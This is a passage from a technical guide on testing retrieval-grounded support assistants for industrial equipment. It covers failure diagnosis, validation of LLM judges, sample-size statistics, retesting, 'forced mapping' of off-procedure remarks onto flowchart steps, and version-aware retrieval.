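2. Did it call the right tools, such as the document search, with the right arguments?
3. Did the search return the required sources?
4. Did the answer cite and follow those sources?
5. Was the answer correct, relevant and complete?

The first "no" answer is the root cause, and later ones are not counted as separate causes. If the assistant never called the search, for example, adjusting how results are ranked won't help. Ordinary software checks the tools, the retrieved sources and the citations. An LLM judge scores faithfulness and answer quality, but its scores alone can't make a run pass or fail.

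The assistant passed five of ten test scenarios. It failed four at the second stage because the required search call and its arguments were missing, and one at the fourth stage because the answer cited only one of two required groups of sources. Earlier, less complete tests had produced much better results. The search found every required source when the researchers tested it separately on six scenarios. The chosen model, GPT-5.6 Terra, had passed all 15 runs of a smaller test, but that test covered only five scenarios, each run three times.

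Using a different model to choose the tools improved the tool measurements in all four search failures, but only two of the runs then passed. The other two still had wrong search arguments. Fixing one fault can reveal another, so the team has to rerun the case after each fix. Ten scenarios are enough to illustrate the method but too few to estimate how often each stage fails.

The pump assistant's F12 answer first fails at the third stage, because the results don't include the 3.1 passage. A team that measured only faithfulness would miss this failure.

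Jiang and colleagues divide retrieval failures further by whether the answer exists anywhere in the collection. If a wider search finds it, the search needs fixing, and otherwise someone has to write the missing page. On their Argonne test questions, 76% of the facts missing from the retrieved passages were already in the collection, so better retrieval would have helped. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) describes a customer-support test in which the quoted evidence was insufficient in 22 of 132 cases. Better retrieval would have done little there, because the articles themselves usually lacked a specific step.

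The automatic diagnosis can be wrong. The Argonne system agreed with experts on 123 of 150 cases, and on 40 of the 52 kept out of its development. An expert should therefore confirm the cause before the team starts an expensive repair.

### Faults in the test itself

The test software may also cause a surprising result. *MuninAI* describes a comparison in which two versions of an assistant seemed equally faithful across three runs. The logs had left out some of the retrieved passages, so the judge couldn't find the support for claims based on them. Repeating the test didn't help because every run had the same gap. With complete logs, the two versions differed in faithfulness.

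Grynets and colleagues had a similar problem in a separate project to translate database code, when one network outage produced 109 apparent translation failures. They now record such cases as inconclusive. They also score a system that does nothing, as a baseline. In that project, an empty translation beat the real system on every headline measure they had published until then.

A program that refuses every question never hallucinates. If it also gets the best overall score, the team can't use that score to decide whether to launch a support assistant.

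### Checking the judge against experts

If an LLM judge grades the test answers, the choice of judge can change the scores considerably. Laskar and colleagues had five LLM judges grade the same conversations by 17 models. GPT-5.4 passed 33.8% of its scenarios when GPT-5.5 was the judge and 58.6% when Gemma 4 31B was. All five judges ranked GPT-5.4 first, so any of them could have been used to pick the best model, but their pass rates were not a dependable measure of how often it succeeds.

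To validate a judge, experts grade a sample of answers without seeing its verdicts, using the same instructions and documents. In this invented example, they grade 200 answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Experts accept (180) | 176 | 4 |
| Experts reject (20) | 12 | 8 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 184 answers, or 92%. That sounds good, but a judge that accepted everything would reach 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the formula as

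κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>),

where *P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *P*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. The experts accept 90% of the answers and the judge accepts 94%, so *P*<sub>e</sub> is 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.852. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.852) / 0.148, or about 0.46. The judge that accepts everything gets 0. In *Judge's Verdict*, pairs of human raters averaged 0.801, which makes a useful comparison. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) describes a stricter test that applies the minimum kappa to the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, so that a lucky small sample is less likely to qualify a judge.

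Kappa still treats accepting a bad answer and rejecting a good one as equal mistakes. Here the judge accepted 12 of the 20 bad answers, or 60%, and the team should report that figure separately. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) calls a verdict "false-lenient" when the judge accepts an answer that a clinician rejects, and "false-strict" in the opposite case. On 50 medical answers, the stricter of two independent clinicians accepted 52%, and four judges accepted 14 to 32 percentage points more. The evidence of leniency was weaker when the judges were compared with the other clinician, so the result also depends on the choice of expert.

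*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that one judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of answers but with the majority of experts on only 51%. The work on TRIVIA+ showed that human labels also contain mistakes, so at least two experts should grade each answer and settle their disagreements before their grades are compared with the judge's.

Once the team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the judge's scores, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the share of good answers that the judge accepts and *q*<sub>0</sub> the share of bad answers that it rejects. If the true share of good answers is *θ*, the judge accepts a share *p* = *θq*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>). Solving for *θ* gives

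*θ* = (*p* + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (*q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1).

In the example, *q*<sub>1</sub> is 176/180, or 97.8%, and *q*<sub>0</sub> is 8/20, or 40%. If this judge accepts 90% of a new set of answers, only about 79% are actually good. This estimate is rough because *q*<sub>0</sub> comes from just 20 bad answers and could plausibly be between 22% and 61%. The true share of good answers could then be between about 60% and 87%. The best way to narrow this range is to have experts grade more bad answers, for instance by adding known errors from past tickets.

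LLM judges are common, but any particular one may be unreliable, and many researchers skip at least part of the work of checking theirs. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 36 of 49 studies reported no test for bias in the judge, such as a preference for longer answers.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose that an assistant passes all *n* tests. If its true failure rate is *p* and failures are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which that chance is 5%:

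(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

For 300 tests, *p* is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same result, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Small samples are another reason to count hazardous tasks separately. If a test of 300 questions includes only 20 hazardous ones and the assistant passes them all, it might still fail almost one in seven hazardous questions in use. A single failure in 300 questions raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%. If a judge that catches only 40% of errors finds none in 300 answers, the limit is about 2.5%.

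The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what users will ask. Ten wordings of one question don't count as ten independent tests, and neither do repeated runs. The most frequent opening question in the Argonne logs appeared 33 times, so the team should merge such repeats or at least report results with and without merging.

Real trials are often small. In *SuSi-RAG*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a maintenance assistant on a Bosch production line that compares details such as the station, component and error code with past maintenance records. They tested it on 26 questions before putting it into service. It ranked the right source document first for 25 of them (96.2%), while ordinary vector search did so for 16.

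The researchers give a 95% interval of 81.1 to 99.3%, calculated with Wilson's formula. For an observed share *s* and *z* = 1.96, the interval is

[*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The assistant might therefore rank the wrong document first for anywhere from fewer than one question in 100 to almost one in five. If it ranked the right document first for 288 of 300 questions, nearly the same share, the interval would be only 93.1 to 97.7%.

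The small test is better evidence that SuSi-RAG improved on the older system. SuSi-RAG succeeded on nine questions that the older system failed, and never failed one that the older system got right. If the two systems were equally good, a result that one-sided would have a probability of 2 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.4%.

An expert also rated the answers to 23 of the questions from 0 to 3. SuSi-RAG earned 58 of the 69 possible points, or 84.1%, compared with 44.9% for the older system. The 11 lost points could come from eleven slightly flawed answers, or from three completely wrong ones and one poor one, and on a production line that difference matters more than the percentage.

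The assistant then gave 10,664 answers over eight months. Users flagged 529, and experts confirmed that 400 of these were wrong, or 3.75% of all answers. The interval around this figure is narrow (3.41 to 4.13%) because the sample is large, but it doesn't account for errors in the unflagged answers, which nobody checked. The real error rate could therefore be well above this interval.

Fixed recommendations for sample size are only a starting point. In *The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications*, Abeysinghe and Circi (2024) relay advice to use at least 100 questions, four experts and 10 to 60 of the intended users, though their own experiment used 40 questions. Even if an assistant answered 100 questions without a failure, its true failure rate could still be 3%, which may be acceptable for part numbers but not for isolation steps.

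### A safety chatbot that operators didn't test

In *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot*, Singh, Hamilton and colleagues (2025) used automatic scoring to narrow the options, then had experts choose between the finalists. Their chatbot gives factory workers safety training based on regulations, official safety guidance and machine manuals. For the main test, the researchers wrote 60 questions from a collaborative robot's documentation, and safety professionals or other researchers reviewed them.

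The 24 pipelines tested combined six search methods, two models and either three or seven retrieved passages. A GPT-5 judge compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong. GPT-5 mini averaged 73% correct, and the smaller GPT-5 nano averaged 62%. Averages for the search methods ranged from 50% to 77%, while the number of passages made almost no difference. The two best pipelines used GPT-5 mini with seven passages. The one with OpenAI's keyword search got 52 questions right (86.7%), and the one with OpenAI's semantic search got 50.

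Eleven safety engineers and academic researchers (ten according to the abstract) then compared these two pipelines on ten of the questions. For each question, they saw the reference answer and both replies, without knowing which pipeline produced which reply, and chose the reply closer to the reference. They preferred keyword search in 45 of the 110 comparisons and semantic search in 29, and called 36 a tie.

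The evidence is too weak to justify the researchers' conclusion that the experts confirmed the judge's ranking and "decisively supported" keyword search. The 110 comparisons share only ten questions, and even if they were all independent, two equally good pipelines would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The automatic scoring was useful for removing the weakest search methods, but a gap of two questions in 60 is too small to show which of the remaining methods is better.

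The experts also didn't judge whether an answer was safe, so two replies that left out the same warning could tie. No front-line operators took part, although the chatbot is for people like them. Singh and colleagues plan to study less technically experienced users later. The winning pipeline's 86.7% has an interval of about 76 to 93%, and is probably somewhat high because the researchers chose the best of 24 pipelines on the same questions. They describe the chatbot as a tool for training and decision support and exclude urgent actions such as an emergency stop, and the test gives no reason to extend its use to those.

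### Deciding whether to launch

Bosch's researchers required an answer accuracy of at least 70% for SuSi-RAG to be useful. A single average like that can't distinguish a wrong menu name from a missing isolation step, so a team should set limits by the worst plausible result of an error. These limits are illustrative:

| Worst plausible result | Highest acceptable failure rate | Tests needed if none fails |
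|---|---|---|
| A few lost minutes | 5% | 59 |
| Damaged equipment or a stopped line | 1% | 299 |
| Injury | 0.1% | 2,995 |

Few teams can have experts grade 2,995 answers about hazardous tasks, and a team that can't has no statistical basis for claiming that its assistant meets the strictest limit. In that case, it is safer for software to display the manual's whole procedure or for a person to answer. The team would still have to test whether the assistant selects the right procedure. The team should also write down its limits before seeing the results, because a result that narrowly misses a limit is easy to excuse afterwards.

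A trial with support staff can come next. In the first stage, the assistant drafts replies to live tickets, but staff answer without seeing the drafts, and experts later compare the drafts with the replies staff sent. In the second stage, staff see the drafts and correct them before sending. The team can then open the assistant to customers for low-risk questions.

At Argonne, support experts review every ticket draft and send it from their own email program, because the system can't send messages itself. This shows the review is workable, but Jiang and colleagues didn't compare it with a direct launch, so its effect on harm is unknown. Experienced staff may also notice a missing step that a customer wouldn't. The last trial before launch should therefore include the intended users and record what they do with the answers.

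### Retesting after a change

Severity limits and staff trials are based mainly on custom and engineering judgement. The evidence for retesting is stronger, because answers change even when nobody has changed the system. When Jiang and colleagues reran an unchanged assistant without its stored replies, about a quarter of responses changed. In one run, the result changed for 27 of 188 responses, but the overall rate moved by only 1.6 percentage points. A team that compares only averages would miss most of these changes.

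They then tested a new prompt meant to stop the assistant from asking unnecessary questions. The rerun of the old prompt shows how much the results would have changed without the new one.

| Result on 288 questions | Old prompt | Old prompt, rerun | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 asked a clarifying question | 145 | 128 | 101 |
| GPT-5.6 asked a clarifying question | 69 | 68 | 37 |
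| Claude Opus 4.8 failed to ask a necessary one | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 failed to ask a necessary one | 15 | 17 | 24 |

With Claude Opus 4.8, the assistant asked 44 fewer questions than in the first run, but the number had fallen by 17 without any change to the prompt. The new prompt also made both models more likely to answer when they should have asked which system the user had. For a pump, that could mean giving the 2.x procedure to someone with firmware 3.1. A team that changes a prompt therefore has to measure both how often the assistant asks unnecessary questions and how often it answers when it should ask.

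Gains from rewording a prompt can disappear when the model changes. Grynets and colleagues rewrote the descriptions that a model used to sort messages by purpose. The new wording raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points with GPT-4.1 nano but made no difference with Claude Haiku 4.5. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, accuracy fell by 3.4 points, which the researchers treated as inconclusive.

To compare versions, they run each one several times and measure the gap between its best and worst scores. They count a difference between versions only if it is larger than the two gaps added together. They rejected one apparent gain of 18.7 points because the repeated runs varied by 20.3. This rule protects against false improvements but is too insensitive to rule out new harm, so if a new version leaves out an isolation step even once, the team should hold the release and investigate.

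Document updates should be tested on the questions they are meant to improve and on others they shouldn't affect. When Jiang and colleagues added a page on AI coding assistants to an offline copy of the collection, completeness with Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 12% to 30% on the four questions the page covered. On 64 other questions, completeness was 41% with the page and 44 to 45% in two runs without it. For the pump controller, adding a 3.2 manual could lower the ranking of the 3.1 passages, so the team should rerun the F12 questions for every version.

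Repeated tuning on the same questions gradually makes them useless as a test. While developing their diagnostic software, Jiang and colleagues kept 52 of the 150 expert-labelled cases out of all design decisions. They tried twelve changes and kept three. Agreement with the experts rose from 73 to 83 on the 98 cases used for development, and from 35 to 40 on the 52 held-back cases. A support team can likewise set aside a third of its tickets and replace them with new ones after using them to choose between versions.

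## Real instructions given at the wrong moment

A good set of test questions includes situations the manual doesn't cover, such as a fault that returns right after a correct reset. An assistant that keeps closely to the manual can still fail these cases by giving a genuine instruction that is irrelevant to what the user has just reported.

### A procedure as a graph

Many troubleshooting procedures are flowcharts, which software can store as graphs. Each step is a node, and each exit from a step carries the observation that permits the move to the next one. Suppose the pump controller's 3.1 manual has this procedure for an F12 fault that keeps coming back:

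| Step | Instruction | Exits |
|---|---|---|
| A | Check the inlet valve. | Closed: go to B. Open: go to C. |
| B | Open the valve, then follow the full reset procedure. | End |
| C | Isolate the motor and inspect the inlet filter. | Blocked: go to D. Clean: go to E. |
| D | Clean the filter, then follow the full reset procedure. | End |
| E | Call the service department. | End |

At step C, the technician reports, "There's a crack in the filter housing." That doesn't establish whether the filter is blocked or clean, so the procedure has no next step. If the assistant answers with step D anyway, the technician may restart a pump with a cracked housing.

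Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026), in *DIAGFLOWBENCH*, call this error forced mapping. In their notation, *V* is the set of steps in the procedure, *v*<sub>*t*</sub> is the current step, *o*<sub>*t*</sub> is the user's remark and *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the step that the assistant names. A remark is off-procedure if it entails none of the observations on the exits of *v*<sub>*t*</sub>. No step is then correct, and the reply falls into one of three groups:

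| Outcome | Condition | Reply to the cracked housing |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is not in *V*. | "Seal the crack with epoxy." |
| Forced mapping | *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is in *V*, but *o*<sub>*t*</sub> entails no observation that leads to it. | "Clean the filter, then follow the full reset procedure." |
| Correct refusal | The assistant names no step, and instead redirects the user, hands over or asks for clarification. | "The procedure doesn't cover a cracked housing. Leave the motor isolated while I connect you to support." |

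In plain words, the assistant invents a step, picks a real step for no good reason, or recognises that the procedure doesn't apply.

### Ten models on 50 industrial flowcharts

Gil de Avalle and colleagues measured how often models do each of these, in a study accepted for the industry track of the language-technology conference EMNLP. They took 50 troubleshooting flowcharts from one consumer manufacturer, covering equipment such as conveyor belts, inspection cameras and placement robots. The flowcharts have 7 to 60 steps and average 31. A language model disguised the company's details, and the company's experts confirmed that this preserved the logic.

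Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote the technician's side of conversations that follow paths through the flowcharts, including versions with typing errors and workshop shorthand. For a copy of each conversation, it also wrote about two off-procedure remarks. It saw the current step and its exits, and had to report something that matched none of them. A second call to the same model discarded remarks that did match an exit, and two doctoral researchers removed conversations that sounded unnatural. This left 838 pairs, or 1,676 conversations, with 1,654 off-procedure remarks of three kinds:

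- Half were coverage gaps, symptoms for which the procedure has no branch, such as a new scoring mark on a guide rail.
- About 30% were specific faults missing from the current step's exits, such as a crack in an insert.
- About 20% were unrelated questions, such as where to find the lockout instructions for a safety audit.

Each model received the whole flowchart in its prompt and was told to name one next step, stop at the end of the procedure, and suggest no step if the technician's observation matched none. Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted the replies to off-procedure remarks into the three outcomes. On a sample of 100, its agreement with human labels (kappa 0.79) was close to the agreement between the two human annotators (0.83).

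| Model | Right next step, ordinary remarks | Fabrication | Forced mapping | Correct refusal | Right next step just after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.0% | 3.0% | 15.7% | 81.3% | 4.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 70.3% | 4.1% | 22.1% | 73.9% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.0% | 2.4% | 25.6% | 72.0% | 1.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.6% | 5.3% | 27.6% | 67.1% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 73.7% | 6.3% | 28.8% | 64.9% | 5.0% |
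| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.8% | 5.0% | 29.3% | 65.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 75.4% | 5.3% | 36.4% | 58.3% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76.2% | 2.2% | 43.1% | 54.7% | 1.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 8.6% | 51.9% | 39.4% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 70.1% | 5.1% | 67.4% | 27.4% | 1.9% |

Forced mapping was far more common than fabrication in every model. GPT-OSS 120B invented the fewest steps but gave a real, inapplicable one in 43.1% of cases, so a team that counted only inventions would have ranked it first. Neither size nor age predicted the result, and Llama 3.3 70B did better than both newer Llama 4 models. The judge's mistakes don't explain differences this large. Most of its disagreements with people were about whether an answer was forced mapping or a refusal. The researchers estimate that these disagreements could shift the forced-mapping rate by 8.7 percentage points at most, and by less than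 4 for eight of the ten models.

Models also named further steps after the procedure had ended. They stopped correctly in 38.8 to 98.5% of cases, but the lower figures may understate how often they did. The scoring software treated a reply as naming a step if the two shared as little as 5% of their combined vocabulary, so it may have counted some ordinary closing remarks as errors.

The forced-mapping rates may also be somewhat too high. The screening compared each remark only with the exits of the current step, but the prompt called for refusal only when a remark matched nothing in the whole flowchart. A model could therefore follow its instructions by naming a matching branch elsewhere in the flowchart and still be marked wrong.

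The conversations are synthetic, in English and based on one manufacturer's procedures. None of the ten models is among the most capable of late 2026, so current models may well make this mistake less often. The study also gave the models the whole flowchart, whereas a retrieval-grounded assistant must first find the right one. It is therefore better evidence that low fabrication can hide a serious problem than of how common forced mapping would be on a particular support desk.

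### Why a grounding check passes these answers

A grounding check would compare "Clean the filter, then follow the full reset procedure" with the manual, find the same sentence there and pass it. In the notation above, the check establishes that *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is in *V*, which is true of every forced mapping. Limiting the model to a closed list of steps likewise prevents fabrication but not forced mapping. To catch the error, software must track which step the technician has reached and what they have just reported.

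Gil de Avalle and colleagues expect people to miss the error as well, because a documented step looks authoritative. That is plausible, but they didn't test it with technicians.

The models had much more trouble refusing remarks about the equipment (coverage gaps) than unrelated questions. GPT-OSS 120B refused 98.5% of the unrelated questions but only 38.6% of the coverage gaps. Across the ten models, the rate of forced mapping ranged from 24.0 to 78.2% for coverage gaps. For unrelated questions, it was 0.3 to 10.1% in nine models and 42.7% in Qwen3 30B.

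The researchers attribute this to shared vocabulary. A remark about a scoring mark on the guide rail uses the same words as the steps for inspecting that rail, so one of those steps becomes a likely continuation. But the three kinds of remark also differ in subject, and the study didn't test different wordings of the same remark, so vocabulary may be only part of the cause. If the explanation is right, technicians who use the manual's own terms face the greatest risk. A safeguard that measures similarity to the manual would also give its highest scores in the cases where a misplaced instruction is most likely.

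A better prompt reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. The instruction to refuse had been one rule among several, so the researchers wrote a second prompt that made deciding whether to refuse the main task. They tested it on the three models that already refused most often, and forced mapping fell from 15.7% to 9.0% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 22.1% to 11.6% for Nemotron 3 Super and from 25.6% to 11.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They describe refusal as the only objective in this test, but the prompt still let the model name a next step when one applied. They also tested it only on off-procedure remarks, so the results don't show how often it would make a model refuse ordinary reports.

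### The turn after a mistake

After a fabrication or forced mapping, models named the right step for the technician's next ordinary report only 1.0 to 9.1% of the time (last column of the results table), compared with 70.1 to 85.0% in conversations without off-procedure remarks. After a correct refusal, they wrongly refused the next valid report at most 0.5% of the time.

Part of this collapse may come from the script. The technician's lines are fixed, so they continue from the original step even after bad advice. Suppose the model has wrongly recommended step D in response to the cracked housing, and the technician's next line is "The filter's blocked," for which D is the right answer. A model that treats D as already done and moves on counts as lost, although a real technician might have cleaned the filter by then. Overall accuracy was also higher after the off-procedure remarks than before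 them, which is hard to reconcile with a model that stays lost until the end. The researchers attribute the higher accuracy to the richer context late in a conversation.

Models also recovered poorly in a test where the simulated user does react to the assistant. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 126 fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. Language models wrote most of the trees and experts reviewed them. Partway through each conversation, the user corrects an earlier statement, as a technician might after misreading a gauge. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all the faults in 53.8% of the cases and GPT-5 in 50.3%. Models most often failed by repeating a question the user had already answered, and they almost never detected that they had strayed from the right path.

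### Checking the report against the current step

Gil de Avalle and colleagues propose a separate check that compares the user's latest remark with the current step and its exits. They argue that it shouldn't depend solely on language models, which could be misled by the same familiar words. They didn't build one. For the pump assistant, it could work like this:

1. Software records that the technician is at step C, instead of leaving the model to infer it from the conversation.
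2. A matcher receives the technician's remark, the instruction at C and three options: "blocked", "clean" and "neither".
3. If the remark supports one exit, the software moves to the next step, and the model may put that step into words.
4. If the answer is "neither", the software stays at C. The assistant asks about the filter, answers a side question or, for a cracked housing, hands over.
5. An output filter blocks any reply that contains an instruction from another step.

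*FloCA* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that covers most of this. Software tracks the current step and controls every move between steps, while the language model only matches the user's remark to an exit from the step and words the reply. If no exit fits, the system stays on the same step and asks again. If the user asks how to carry out a check, the system looks up an answer and then returns to that step.

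On 484 test cases about faulty cars and laptops, *FloCA* with GPT-5 went through every required step in order in 90.9% of cases. GPT-5 alone did so in 79.3% of cases when given the whole flowchart as text and 29.4% when given it as a picture. Tracking the position after side questions accounted for little of the gain, since the rate fell only to 89.6% when GPT-5 had to work out the current step from the conversation instead. The rate fell more, to 83.0%, when GPT-5 chose the starting step from the whole flowchart.

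This design prevents jumps to unconnected steps, but the model can still choose the wrong exit. With GPT-5, matching errors caused failures in 8.1% of the cases. In one, the system asked whether a fusible link had blown. The user replied, "There does not appear to be a blown fusible link," and the model chose "yes". In another, the user replied, "Yes, I can check that," and the model again chose "yes", although the user hadn't checked anything yet. The second error is a small case of forced mapping, since the reply supported neither exit. Misread statements like the first made up 48% of the matching errors, vague or indirect replies 40%, and confusion over negatively worded questions 12%.

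A stricter matcher can check whether the user has answered the question before it interprets the answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each patient's reply is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether the answer is yes or no, and whether the patient sounds uncertain. The system moves on only after a definite answer. On 37,200 synthetic replies to questions from 100 medical flowcharts, it moved correctly or safely stayed where it was 99.1% of the time. It recognised 98.3% of the off-topic replies.

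The off-topic replies in this test were completely irrelevant to the question, so the large apparent improvement on the same model's 36.4% forced mapping in DiagFlowBench may be misleading. GPT-4o mini had already refused 97.9% of the unrelated questions in DiagFlowBench without any such check. It did worse on coverage gaps, where it forced 50.5% of the remarks into the procedure, and Liu and colleagues didn't test anything comparable. A support team would therefore have to test its matcher on symptoms that sound as if they belong to the current step.

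When replies were brief, such as "nope", the medical system confidently took the wrong exit 1.9% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong exit over ten such replies is about 17%.

### Readings, prerequisites and a way back

Software can avoid some of these errors by reading data directly from the equipment. If the pump controller reports the position of the inlet valve, the software doesn't have to interpret the technician's words at step A. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer-support system of this kind, in which software chooses the next step from the results of database and other tool calls, and the model sees one step at a time. In that test, a conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, unnecessary or out of order.

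| Conversations with GPT-4o | Whole procedure in the prompt | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The user lacks required information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

Tracking the position made no difference when conversations went to plan, but it made a large difference when something went wrong. A team that tested only ordinary conversations would conclude that it wasn't worth building. Observe.AI, the researchers' company, uses the design for more than 6,000 calls a day, so it is practical at that scale, but the call volume doesn't show how often callers get the wrong step.

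A looser method lets the model choose its own path but rejects any step whose prerequisites are unmet. *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated users who changed their minds, skipped steps or gave irrelevant answers. On the researchers' own workflows, GPT-4o with this check completed the user's main task in 32.0% of these conversations, while the best prompt-only version completed about 18%. With users who kept to the workflow, GPT-4o with the check completed 67.7%. For the pump, the check would stop the assistant from recommending a reset before the motor is isolated. But if the only listed prerequisites for step D were an open valve and an isolated motor, it would still allow step D after the user reported a cracked housing. The observation that leads to step D ("the filter is blocked") therefore has to be a prerequisite too.

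All of these designs need someone to turn the manual into a graph. *StepFly* (2025), a system for IT incidents, first repairs the guides and then extracts their steps. The paper reports quality problems in a study of 92 real troubleshooting guides, and a success rate of about 94% with GPT-4.1 after the repair and extraction. An expert should still review every exit from each step, because one wrong exit would misdirect every technician who reaches that step.

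The graph also needs a route for reports that match none of its other routes. *HEXIS* (2026) describes software that turns written instructions for AI agents into graphs in which the last exit from every unfinished step can always be taken. A support team could connect that exit to a handover. *HEXIS* also limits every loop, which would keep the assistant from asking about the filter forever.

Checking the order of steps can't replace checking the whole answer. Laskar and colleagues used simple rules to check whether a support assistant had called the required tools, recovered from any call to an unavailable tool and ended the conversation. Ministral 8B passed these rules in 86.8% of conversations, but five LLM judges, which also assessed whether it had followed the workflow and solved the problem, passed it in an average of only 10.8%.

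Returning to an earlier step is harder than moving to the next one. *FloCA* has no way to go back when a user admits misreading something. *StateM* (2026), which describes a similar control system for software agents, records a new step only after all the required checks succeed, but it generally can't reverse what has already happened outside its own records. Likewise, if the technician reports a blocked filter, resets the pump and then notices the cracked housing, the software can change its record from D back to C, but the motor is already running. The assistant therefore has to ask what the technician has done since the mistaken report, and have the motor isolated again before anyone inspects the filter again.

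## Faithful answers from wrong, outdated or misread documents

Software that tracks every step of a procedure can still guide a technician through the wrong manual. A grounding check compares the reply only with the retrieved text, so even a flawless check will pass an accurate quotation of the 2.x reset procedure when the technician has firmware 3.1.

An answer based on a document that doesn't apply to the user's equipment can be faithful to that document and reach the user. A faithful answer can also be faulty because the applicable document contains an error, the software that converted it to text introduced one, or the answer leaves something out.

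### Superseded versions and product variants

Two versions of a manual usually share most of their wording, so their embeddings are nearly the same, and a version number in the question hardly affects the ranking. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the machine-learning library PyTorch, where one component gained a `bias` parameter in version 2.1. For a question about the parameter's default value in version 2.0, an ordinary search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, because only the pages for later versions describe the parameter. A model working from those results could faithfully report the default value from a later version, even though the parameter doesn't exist in 2.0.

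The researchers then wrote 869 test questions, with a language model's help, about 882 versions of open-source software documents. GPT-5.4 mini answered them with three kinds of search:

| Search | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding search | 40.5% |
| Search filtered by document and version | 85.5% |
| Full system, which also indexes the changes between versions | 94.4% |

The filter uses a language model to identify the document and version a question concerns, then limits the search to passages labelled with both. The labels can come from file names and headers or, where these don't give a version, from a language model that reads the document. Both sources led to similar accuracy.

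A support desk would probably see a smaller gain than the jump from 40.5% to 85.5%. About half of the questions were requests to list versions or to say when something had changed, and ordinary search handles both poorly. The full system also did far better than ordinary search on a British legal collection (74.8% against 24.5%), so the benefit isn't limited to software.

Output filtering alone is not enough for questions about changes between document versions. If a technician asks when the pump began restarting after a reset, there may be no page that gives the answer, because finding it requires comparing two manuals. The full system compares consecutive versions in advance and stores each difference as a separate entry. Without those entries, GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy on unrecorded changes fell from 86% to 59%. About 88% of the failures on change questions were confident wrong answers rather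 than refusals.

Gaps in the archive matter less if the assistant acknowledges them. When Stuhlmann and colleagues kept only 26% of the versions, their system identified the exact version in which a change occurred in 19.6% of cases, but it found the right interval between the remaining versions in 85.0%. An assistant with only the 2.4 and 3.1 manuals should therefore reply that the change came somewhere between those versions.

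A technician with a 2.x pump needs the 2.x manual even when a newer one exists, so preferring the newest document can select the wrong one. Release dates don't reliably order versions either. Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and a method that organises documents by date scored only 52.1% in the test. Validity dates are useful for documents that expire, such as temporary service bulletins.

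Equipment also varies by model, region, voltage and serial number, and each of these can become another condition in the filter. For the pump, a passage would have to meet all of these:

- Its product is the user's controller model.
- Its firmware range includes 3.1.
- Its serial-number range, if it has one, includes the user's pump.
- Its expiry date, if it has one, hasn't passed.

A missing firmware label shouldn't count as "applies to every version", or the unlabelled 2.x passage would get through. For hazardous tasks, it is safer to exclude unlabelled passages until someone labels them. Stuhlmann and colleagues did not test product variants or products whose old and new versions receive updates in parallel, so their accuracy figures may not hold for either.

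### Documents that conflict or contain errors

Two applicable documents can disagree. Suppose a service bulletin for firmware 3.1 extends the reset from five seconds to eight, but nobody has updated the manual. A grounding check that keeps only the highest passage score would pass an answer with either figure. The model may also fail to detect the conflict, much as the models in GRAB-RAG often accepted a misleading passage.

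The support team can settle many of these conflicts in advance by recording which document replaces which and ranking documents by authority. A safety bulletin might outrank the manual, which might outrank an old ticket. Software can then remove replaced instructions before they reach the model. The assistant then only has to show the user conflicts between documents of equal rank, or hand them over to a person.

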